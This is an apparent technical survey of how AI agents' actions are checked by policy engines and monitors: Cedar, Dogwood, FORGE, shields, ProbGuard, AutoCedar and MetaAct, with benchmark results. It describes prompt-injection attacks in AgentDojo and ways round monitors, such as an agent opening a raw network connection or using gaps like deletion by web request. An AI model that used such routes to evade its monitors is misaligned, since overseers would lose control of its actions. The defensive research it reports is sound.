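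- **Changes to the rules.** According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a temporal rule ends the active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. An administrator who adjusts a rule at noon therefore also resets the day's totals.
- **Length of memory.** A condition can look back 24 hours at most. If a revocation of access were recorded as an event, a rule for P3 would stop blocking emails a day later, although P3 has no time limit.
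- **Parallel calls.** An agent can request several actions at once. InfoQ recounts an example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three. A rule that adds up requests denies the third.

Counting requests also has a drawback, since a transfer that the engine allowed but the bank rejected still uses up part of the budget. And the one-use approval cannot be enforced by counting requests, because the transfer being checked would then block itself. Two transfers requested at the same moment could therefore both rely on one approval.

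Dogwood also lacks the automatic analysis that Cedar allows, which is why AWS made it a separate language. For P2, a deployer who needs a firm daily cap can more simply have the payment service keep the total, because the service handles every transfer from every session.

### Where the data came from

Neither Cedar nor Dogwood deals well with the difficult half of P1, which is determining whether an email contains personal data. A classifier can estimate this from the text. A monitor can also check where the text came from, and treat an email as containing personal data if anything used to write it came from a customer's record.

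Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues developed rules of this kind in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They first released the work in February 2026 as a "policy compiler" and later named the system FORGE. While the agents run, FORGE builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results. An edge from one event to another means the later one may depend on the earlier one. Each message from a model gets an edge from everything in the prompt that produced it.

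Authors write the rules in Datalog, a logic language in which `X :- Y, Z` means that X is true if Y and Z are. For the assistant, P1 might become:

```
Personal(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_customer_record", _).
Personal(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Personal(d).

Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), Recipient(a, r),
           not Approved(r), Personal(a).
```

Suppose the assistant reads a customer's record (event 1), and the model composes a reply (event 2) and then requests an email to an unapproved address (event 3). The first line marks event 1 as personal. The second line is recursive, so it passes the mark to event 2, which depends on event 1, and then to event 3. The last rule then denies the email. The same two lines work however many steps separate the record from the email, which would be awkward to express in a language without recursion.

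In FORGE, as in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission. If the rules neither allow nor deny an action, FORGE applies the default that the deployer set.

FORGE draws the edges from the structure of the calls, so text planted in a document cannot remove an edge by misstating where data came from. But the method overestimates how far data has travelled. Once a customer's record is in the prompt, every later message from that model counts as personal, even a simple "thank you". For a single agent with one continuous conversation, the P1 rule therefore has much the same effect as banning emails to unapproved recipients after the agent reads a record. The graph makes more difference when several agents work at once, because an agent that has received nothing from the one that read the record can still email those recipients.

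Tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, show the drawbacks of this caution. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent with two rule sets in FORGE. The strict one blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context. The other checks, for each action, whether the user requested it and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The comparison also includes a filter for which a model picks a short allowlist of tools based on the user's request. All four configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results.

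| Configuration | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Allowlist of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules on each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful calls. Excluding those attacks, the success rates against FORGE fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. Both rule sets protect better than the tool allowlist, but the allowlist lets the agent do more of its work. The better choice depends on how much harm a successful attack could do.

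Enforcement doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. On an airline customer service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, because an agent that learns why its action was blocked can often correct it. The gain was largest for GPT-5.2 (63.0% to 77.5%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. In a system of several agents that query a US drug database, FORGE required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before accessing it. This reduced the number of unauthorised queries in 15 runs from 40 to zero, and all 15 answers were still correct.

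Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the rules deny will execute, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. An agent that opens a raw network connection from its own code bypasses the monitor. If a dependency is missing from the record, data that reaches the agent through it carries no mark.

### Duties and exemptions

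The rules so far all end in permitting, forbidding or interrupting an action. Organisations also impose duties, such as reporting large payments to the accountant, and grant exemptions from them. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, deals with both. Besides permissions and prohibitions, a deontic policy language has obligations, and dispensations that waive an obligation in certain circumstances. For the assistant, an author might write:

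O(report *x* to the accountant within 1 hour | *x* is a transfer above $5,000)

Waived if *x* is a salary payment

The letter O stands for "it is obligatory that", and the bar for "given that". When the assistant transfers $8,000 to a supplier, the engine opens a duty and records the deadline. It closes the duty when the report appears in the trace. If the hour passes without a report, the trace contains a breach. The duty never takes effect for a salary payment.

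A monitor that can only block actions can forbid further large transfers until the report is sent. This gives the agent a reason to send it, but has no effect if the agent has no more large transfers to make. A more powerful monitor could send the report itself. Hublet, Basin and Krstić study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, using the same family of logic as Dogwood. AgentSpec's `invoke_action` has some of this power, but AgentSpec has no construct for a duty that stays open until someone fulfils it.

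Duties can also conflict with prohibitions. A privacy rule might require the assistant to delete a former customer's emails while a lawsuit forbids deleting them. Cedar cannot express the obligation, and its forbid rules always take precedence. A deontic language lets the author state which rule takes precedence, perhaps depending on the case. Some deontic languages also support reasoning about categories, so if the author declares payslips to be personal data, every rule on personal data covers them.

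These features bring the rules closer to the way organisations write their policies, but they make a rule set harder to check by eye. In Cedar, a reader who finds a matching forbid rule knows that the request is denied. In a language with precedence and waivers, the reader also has to check whether another rule overrides that one.

### How the languages compare

Each language in the table builds its conditions from different elements. AgentSpec's entry depends on its Python predicates, which can do far more than you would expect from its grammar.

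| Language | What a condition can refer to | What the monitor must remember | Default when no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The call, the user's request, and anything a Python predicate computes | Whatever the predicates need from the trace | Permit |
| Cedar | The call's arguments and facts about the caller | Nothing | Forbid |
| Dogwood | The same, plus earlier requests, results and errors, with counts, sums and time limits | The session's events, for up to 24 hours | Forbid |
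| Datalog in FORGE | The call, the caller's identity, and every recorded event the call may depend on | A graph of messages, calls and results | The deployer's choice |
| Deontic languages | Permissions, prohibitions, duties, waivers and precedence | Open duties and their deadlines | Depends on the system |

Cedar is enough for P1's list of approved recipients, so there is little reason to keep the extra records that the other languages need. It makes sense to choose a language for each rule, and AWS's system allows this because the same set can contain both plain Cedar rules and temporal ones.

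### What Microsoft's specification standardises

A rule has no effect unless the agent's software consults it. Every agent framework does this in its own way, so an organisation that uses several has to connect its rules to each one separately. In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, which is still in beta, to standardise this connection. The rules themselves are written in an existing policy language, such as Rego, which is used by the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent.

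The specification defines eight points at which the agent's software can consult the rules: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, before the agent sends its final answer, and when the agent shuts down. At each point the software passes on the item to be judged, such as a tool's arguments, with a snapshot of the wider context. It can also include classifier findings and the tool's security labels. The answer is always allow, warn, deny or escalate. If a check breaks down, the specification calls for failing closed, meaning that the error does not let the action through.

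In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. A configuration file sets a Rego rule to run before each tool call. When a Python program and a Node program load this file and submit the same email to an outside address, both receive "deny". The security team therefore writes the rule once, and it keeps working when developers move the agent to another framework.

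The choice of points is useful for P3, because the agent's software can detect the revocation when the user's message arrives and set a flag, which a rule can check before each tool call. But the specification keeps no history, so any information a rule needs about earlier events must be in the snapshot. For P2, the software would have to include the day's total for each recipient. If it leaves out the earlier transfer of $600, a correct rule will still permit the $500 transfer.

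## How does a forbidden region become a list of forbidden actions?

Rules in Cedar, Dogwood and similar languages name actions, but deployers often want to rule out a state, such as the loss of customer data. A monitor could check one step ahead and block any action that might lead directly into the forbidden region. This works for a transfer that would exceed a cap, because refusing it leaves the account as it was, but it fails when the harm is under way before the last step.

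*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, because in the last few metres no action can save it. The paper's worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither fill up nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank, so the controller may not open it above 93. That threshold is not in the specification; a program derives it from the limit on the water level and a description of how the tank behaves.

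### Working backwards from the forbidden states

The derivation needs a model of the world, consisting of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state and every outcome an action may have. Let *F* be the forbidden region, *A*(*s*) the actions available in state *s*, and Post(*s*, *a*) the states that action *a* may lead to from *s*. The computation builds up a set *U* of states to avoid:

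*U*<sub>0</sub> = *F*

*U*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *U*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*s* : for every *a* ∈ *A*(*s*), Post(*s*, *a*) ∩ *U*<sub>*i*</sub> ≠ ∅}

A state joins *U* if each of its actions has at least one outcome already in *U*. An agent in such a state may be lucky, but it has no way to be sure of staying safe. Because there are finitely many states, *U* eventually stops growing. In any state outside the final *U*, the forbidden actions are those with an outcome in it:

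Forbidden(*s*) = {*a* ∈ *A*(*s*) : Post(*s*, *a*) ∩ *U* ≠ ∅}

Suppose an agent has to migrate a database to a new format, and the only forbidden state is permanent data loss. The migration locks the database, so nobody can make a backup while it runs. Cancelling it halfway can damage the data just as a failed migration can.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, no backup | Make a backup | Idle, backup |
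| | Start migration | Running, no backup |
| | Wait | Idle, no backup |
| Running, no backup | Let it run | Finished, or data lost |
| | Cancel | Idle, no backup, or data lost |
| Idle, backup | Start migration | Running, backup |
| | Wait | Idle, backup |
| Running, backup | Let it run | Finished, or damaged with a backup |
| | Cancel | Idle, backup, or damaged with a backup |
| Damaged, backup | Restore | Idle, backup |
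| Finished | Wait | Finished |

At the start, *U* contains only "data lost". The first round adds "running, no backup", because both of its actions may lose the data. The next round adds nothing, because in "idle, no backup" the agent can stay out of *U* by making a backup or waiting. The only action that leads into *U* from outside is starting the migration without a backup, so the computation forbids that action until a backup exists, even though nobody wrote a rule about migrations or backups.

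A monitor that looked only one step ahead would let the agent start the migration, because starting it does not immediately lose data. The monitor would then detect that both remaining actions are dangerous, but blocking them would not help because the migration would continue anyway.

Once the computation is done, an ordinary policy language can express the result. In Cedar it might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"start_migration", resource)
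unless { context.backup_exists };
```

The computation is useful here because the migration keeps running when the agent stops. If stopping always halted all change, it would be a safe action in every state outside *F*, so no state would be added to *U* and blocking the last step before *F* would be enough. That assumption is nearly true for an assistant that sends emails and makes transfers, but not for an agent that starts long jobs.

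### Events that nobody can prevent

Control theorists worked out this kind of reasoning for factories and communication networks. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) studies a supervisor that watches a process and limits what the process may do next. The supervisor can block some events but not others. Ramadge and Wonham's survey of the theory, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives machine breakdowns and lost packets as examples of events a supervisor cannot block.

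Let *L* be all the sequences of events the process can produce, *K* the sequences the supervisor is supposed to allow, and Σ<sub>u</sub> the events it cannot block. If *K* contains every beginning of its own sequences, the supervisor can enforce it exactly when

*K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

In words, if an unpreventable event can follow an allowed sequence, the longer sequence must be allowed too. When *K* fails this test, it has a unique largest part that passes, though this part may be empty. For finite models, a program can find this part by repeating a calculation until the result stops changing, as in the migration example. A supervisor that allows exactly this part is the least restrictive one that keeps the process within *K*.

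Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to get back to their starting rooms. In the solution, either animal can leave first, and the supervisor then confines the other to its room until the first returns. Requiring that the animals can always get back excludes situations in which both are safe but stuck. For a software agent, a similar requirement would exclude states from which it can no longer finish its task.

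Events the agent cannot prevent can also turn a prohibition into a duty. Suppose a scheduler starts the migration at midnight whatever the agent does, and a backup takes an hour. If no backup is under way after 23:00, the agent can no longer prevent an unprotected migration, so all those states are added to *U*. At 23:00 the only permitted action is to start the backup, but a monitor that can only block actions cannot make the agent start it.

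### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues credit Bloem and others with the 2015 idea of attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. They adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them. They treat the backward computation as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses the least favourable outcomes the model allows. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

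Their shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's chosen action and replace it if unsafe. By replacing actions, a shield can carry out duties. The tank's shield opens the valve when the water gets too low, and a shield for the migration could start the backup at 23:00.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did next.

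*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) extends the computation to rules about change, such as a speed limit, by replacing single states with short histories of recent states. When the algorithm has removed every action from a history, it marks that history as unsafe and works back to the histories before it.

### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield treats an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance like a certainty. If a backup might be unreadable, even a migration with a backup could lose the data, so the shield would never permit a migration. Probabilistic shields take the size of the risk into account.

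Suppose the migration ruins the data in 2% of cases and one backup in twenty is unreadable. Without a backup the chance of loss is 2%, so a limit of 5% permits the migration and a limit of 1% forbids it. With a backup the chance is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%, and both limits permit it. For longer tasks, a program computes the lowest achievable risk *V* from each state:

*V*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is in *F*; otherwise *V*(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

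The sum is the risk of a single action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

A fixed limit on risk may leave the agent with no permitted action when every option is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available. Its shield permits an action if δ × (its risk) is no greater than the lowest risk, so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the lowest risk. This rule does not suit the migration, because waiting carries no risk and any δ above zero would therefore forbid migrating even with a backup.

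The method suits games such as Pac-Man, where the player can rarely avoid danger entirely. In a small maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues' shield raised the share of games that a learning agent won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and errors in the model accumulate over the extra steps.

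Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Under a 5% limit per action, an agent could carry out three unprotected migrations at 2% each, for a total risk of 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 5.9%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields like that of Jansen and colleagues have this flaw. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions and probabilities like the one above.) The paper also proves that no shield can always guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with any agent that respects the limit.

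The proof uses a small example. The agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. The total risk of harm may not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one of the states stays within this limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield observes only the state the agent reaches. If it permits the harmful action in both states, it fails to stop the agent that always causes harm. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with an agent that would choose the action only in that state and so would have stayed within the limit.

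Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but it can let other agents exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always keeps the agent within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. A designer can also decide beforehand where the agent may take risks. In the example, a shield could permit the harmful action in one chosen state and always block it in the other.

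### Learning the risks from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a system from the group that developed AgentSpec, estimates the probabilities from traces. For a household robot agent, the predicates might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard records 30 runs of a task and counts how often one combination of predicate values follows another. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

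The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. Unlike a shield's model, which describes what any agent could do, the chain describes only what this particular agent tends to do and contains no choice of actions. ProbGuard therefore warns about states and doesn't produce a list of forbidden actions.

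Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. With θ = 0.3 it flagged no safe drives, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and one came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the tenth of a second that a check takes. With θ = 0.7 the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive, so a warning at that setting does not help distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

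The household tests used an agent running GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

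Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5. However, a warning is only a better-timed instruction that the agent can ignore, so it cannot guarantee that the agent avoids the forbidden region.

There are also too few recorded traces for a formal guarantee. The researchers calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require 185 to 1,016 traces for each driving model and 530 to about 100,000 for each household model.

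### Shields for language-model agents

Baheri and Wei's shield limits the risk over a whole run. The algorithm starts by permitting every action, then removes actions until the estimated risk, including a margin for error in the probabilities, is within the limit. It gives priority to removals that leave a route to the goal, but guarantees only that the agent can halt. They tested it on a 7 × 7 grid whose squares represent an agent's possible situations. The shield kept the risk over 16 steps below 10% by closing off the area around the hazard, and the agent could still reach the goal.

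*MENTOR* (2026) applies the game approach to tool calls. It follows the agent's calls and their results through a game, and at each point identifies which calls are unsafe and which make progress. For example, it can block a call to book a train from Toronto to Chicago and return the reason and advice as the tool's output. This approach relies on the agent using the advice, which small open-weight models may not do.

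MENTOR can also intervene while the model is writing the call, by changing the probabilities of the next piece of text. It treats a tool's name as unsafe only if every possible call to that tool is unsafe. Otherwise it lets the model write the name and steers it away from unsafe arguments. Unlike blocking a finished call, this method requires access to the model's probabilities during generation.

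### What if the model of the world is wrong?

All these methods depend on a correct description of what actions do. If the description omits an outcome, a shield can permit an action it should block. At PocketOS, deleting a storage volume also deleted its backups. A shield whose model assumed that the backups would survive would have permitted the deletion, because in the model the company could still restore its data. The opposite mistake, including an outcome that cannot happen, causes a shield to block safe actions.

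An event that the model excludes can even make a classical shield permit every action from then on, when a deployer would probably prefer the agent to stop. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so it wins automatically once the environment violates the model.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is often a simulator whose rules a program can read. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically, so the user need not write or inspect it. An agent working with email, databases and other companies' services has no such simulator to generate a model from. Ray adds that shields assume a finite model and a state that a program can check reliably, whereas agents handle unlimited data and checking some rules requires a judge that can make mistakes. The number of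 states also grows quickly with the number of facts in the model.

A monitor's observations may not be enough to determine which state the process is in. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that finding a supervisor is computationally easy when the supervisor can observe the process perfectly, but intractable in general when it cannot.

Probabilities are hard to establish when losses are rare. If 30 test migrations all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the tests support neither the 5% limit nor the 1% limit. Supporting the 5% limit would take 59 migrations without a failure, and supporting the 1% limit would take 299. More tests also cannot correct a model that leaves out an important fact. ProbGuard's estimates also depend on how the agent tends to behave, so they may no longer hold after a developer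 switches to another language model. A classical shield avoids this problem because it is built without assuming which actions the agent will choose.

A small model with a few well-checked facts can still be useful. The migration rule depends on whether a usable backup exists, and a deployer can test that by restoring the backup to a separate server before setting `backup_exists` to true.

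## How can one tell whether the rules say what was meant?

A monitor applies its rules as written, whatever their author intended. A rule can differ from what its author meant, as when someone who wants to cap transfers at $1,000 types 10000. The rule set can also have a gap, a case that its author would want to forbid but no rule covers. The rule about git commands at PocketOS may have matched its author's intention exactly, but it left a gap for deletions by web request.

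Someone who rereads the rules may notice the extra zero, but a gap is harder to notice because there is no text to reread.

### Translating prose into rules

Most prohibitions start out as prose, and a language model can turn the prose into code. AWS offers this for Cedar. An administrator describes which tools the agent may call and when, a model writes the rules, and a program checks that they refer only to real tools and arguments. AWS says such checks make the rules much more accurate but gives no figures.

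Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Planetarium* that a translation can pass checks of this kind and still be wrong. They had models translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language from which a planning program can compute a solution. They judged each translation by turning it and a reference version into graphs of objects and relations, adding every fact that the goal implies, and checking whether the two graphs had the same structure. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. If the user wants a tower of three blocks and the translation specifies two, the planner will build the wrong tower without reporting an error. Dantas and colleagues report that between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations on one benchmark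 were correct.

The GPT-4o figures are from 2024, and more recent results, for access control policies, are better. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models regenerated policies from prose descriptions of them. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced a policy that permitted exactly the same requests as the original in 45.8% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 93.7%. But a description based on a finished policy probably omits less than the requirements people usually write.

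In their own tests, Vatsa and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-6-Luna to write policies. In one, the model wrote the policy directly from the requirements. In the other, it worked within AutoCedar, a system in which a reviewer approves the meaning of each requirement before the model writes any policy. For one test, the researchers used 200 requirements with known correct policies and gave the model the correct schema, which lists the users, actions and attributes that a policy may mention. For the other, they used real requirements for course registration, conference management and health care, had the model write the schema as well, and checked the resulting policies on 316 requests.

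| Measure | Direct | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policy permits exactly the right requests (200 cases) | 66.0% | 89.0% |
| Schema can express the request (316 requests) | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| Policy decides the request correctly (316 requests) | 34.5% | 84.8% |

Almost all the wrong decisions by the directly written policies concerned health care. The model had defined resources and actions so broadly that the policy could not make the distinctions the requirements depended on, and it decided only 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) likewise concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting and validating the prose, not writing the code.

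### What o1's mistakes looked like

Wang and colleagues tested how well an older model, OpenAI's o1, could write AgentSpec rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the coding and household agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

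For the household agent, the paper's abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is normally the share of stopped actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules stopped. Recall matters more for safety because any dangerous action the rules miss goes ahead, and here they miss about 29%. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions goes ahead is about 97%.

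However, the paper's results table gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, a share usually called recall. On that reading, the rules miss 4.44% of dangerous actions, and the chance that they miss at least one in ten such actions is about 37%. Wang and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, so a deployer can't tell from the paper which miss rate to expect.

Some of the rules o1 wrote covered too little. When it had to protect critical configuration files, such as those in `/etc/`, it sometimes covered only the files and directories in its examples. For a law that limits speed in fog or rain, it wrote a rule that applied only in the fast lane.

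Other rules did not match their purpose. A rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle. o1 turned a vague guideline against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. This error came partly from the guideline, and Wang and colleagues recommend writing requirements more precisely.

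### Asking before writing

Questioning the author of the requirements can make them more precise. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate AutoCedar's review with a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". Nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app should refuse everything else.

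Even these few sentences leave room for misreading:

- If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. The schema has to link each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. No later check can catch this mistake, because all of them use the same schema.
- The sentence about the producer could let in someone from outside the band, or it could restrict downloads to a producer who belongs to the band. The "also" in it favours the former.
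- Requirements often list who may do something without indicating whether the list is complete. AutoCedar then asks the reviewer, once for each kind of request. In the album example, the sentence about refusing everything else settles the question.

The reviewer sees each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from, and approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar computes the set *L* of requests that the policy must permit and the set *U* of requests that it may permit. The finished policy *P* has to satisfy

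*L* ⊆ permitted(*P*) ⊆ *U*

If the list is complete, *L* and *U* are the same set, so the requirements leave no request open. Otherwise, they leave open the requests that are in *U* but not in *L*.

When a policy fails this test, a program returns a specific request as a counterexample. To demonstrate this, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The program found that a producer who was not in the band could now download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar prompted the model to tighten the policy.

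The reviewer can be a person or another language model. If the reviewer approves a misreading, the policy will implement it. AutoCedar also checks only the kinds of action that the requirements mention. If the musician's document never mentions deleting tracks, Cedar refuses deletions by default, but no check would catch a rule the model added to permit them.

### Looking for gaps

Reviewing a document sentence by sentence cannot reveal a hazard it omits. Authors can look for such hazards by starting from the harm and working out which actions could cause it, as the backward computation does for a forbidden region. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that no user can specify every permission in advance, because there are too many possible actions and their acceptability depends on context. So some questions will come up only during the task.

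Even a known hazard may be missing from the enforced rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) examines an earlier project on agents that handle medical records. GPT-5.2 had drafted the project's safety policy, and a hazard analysis had extended it. The policy had 88 rules, but the project's researchers wrote guardrails for only 23 of them. They recorded no unsafe runs with the guardrails in place, because they counted only violations of those 23 rules.

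Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera had Gemini 3 Pro translate the whole policy into Cedar. They added some constraints from the earlier project's code and replayed that project's recorded runs. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs in which the earlier guardrails had been active. So the violation rate can be zero even when the rules have large gaps.

It is less clear that all 167 runs should have been blocked. Across the three versions of the agent, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two safety-policy rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Because the runs were recorded, the agent could not respond to a block by asking for confirmation, as a live agent could. Mondl and colleagues measured how much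 of the policy the rules enforced but not how many tasks an agent could still complete, so the rules may be too strict for actual use.

### Learning rules from failures

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills gaps in the rules after an agent fails. It gives a language model records of failed and successful runs, and the model proposes a rule that would have prevented the failure. One test environment is ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In some of its tasks the agent must select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, and selecting the object first can end the run at once.

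The model can only pick from six forms of rule, such as "one kind of action must come before another" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing", and fill in the details. A fixed program then turns the result into a guard that blocks actions.

Before using a guard, MetaAct replays the recorded runs and works out which actions the guard would have blocked. It accepts the guard only if all three of these conditions hold:

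- The guard blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over the successful runs and the failed runs with high enough scores.
- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.

If a guard fails, the model receives examples of useful actions that the guard blocked and wasted steps that it missed, and tries again, for up to three rounds. Records of successful runs were essential. In an early experiment with only failed runs, the proposed guard wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. Replay also helps filter out bad guards. On runs held back for testing, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted guards and 23.1% for rejected ones.

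Zhao and colleagues compared the guards with the same rules written into the prompt.

| Environment | Runs with a violation: no added rule | Rule in the prompt | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted violations with the same guard that enforced the rules. A guard whose rules didn't fit the task would also have recorded almost no violations. Task scores rose by about 10 points in ScienceWorld and 8 in WebShop, on scales of 100, which is better evidence that the rules were sensible.

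MetaAct produced guards for only 10 of the 30 task types in ScienceWorld. In a later analysis, 71% of the rejected candidate guards blocked nothing in the failed runs they were meant to prevent. The model could often describe what had gone wrong but couldn't express it as a rule that applied to the recorded actions. Some failures also fall outside all six forms.

Its rules also varied between runs. Zhao and colleagues ran the process three times on identical evidence, and the resulting guards agreed on 86.1% of decisions. A deployer should therefore test one guard and keep it, since generating it again could change what the agent is allowed to do.

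Failures in a simulation do no real damage. A company that learned its rules from failures on live systems would add a rule against deleting databases only after losing one.

### Checking every possible request

Replay tests a rule on past actions, while Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools from AWS, covers every possible request. It translates the rules into a logical formula whose unknowns are the details of a request, such as the customer's tier or the refund amount. A program called a solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which Cedar has joined, describes this translation as sound, complete and decidable, meaning that the answers are correct, the analysis misses nothing the formula can express, and it always finishes.

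AWS explains the tool through mistakes in the rules for a shop's customer service agent. One rule permits refunds of up to $1,000 if

tier = Gold ∧ tier = Platinum

Suppose a rule joins two customer tiers with "and" where its author meant "or". If no customer has both tiers, the solver finds no request that satisfies the condition, so the rule can never apply. The opposite mistake is a condition that is always true. A discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items permits every order, and adding "or the customer is Platinum" doesn't change that.

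Rules can also be sensible individually but not together. For example, a permit rule lets Gold customers have refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, the permit rule has no effect. An author could cause this by typing the wrong inequality sign when trying to block refunds above $500. AWS runs the analysis when a customer attaches rules to a gateway. If it finds such an error, the operation fails and the customer gets a description of the problem.

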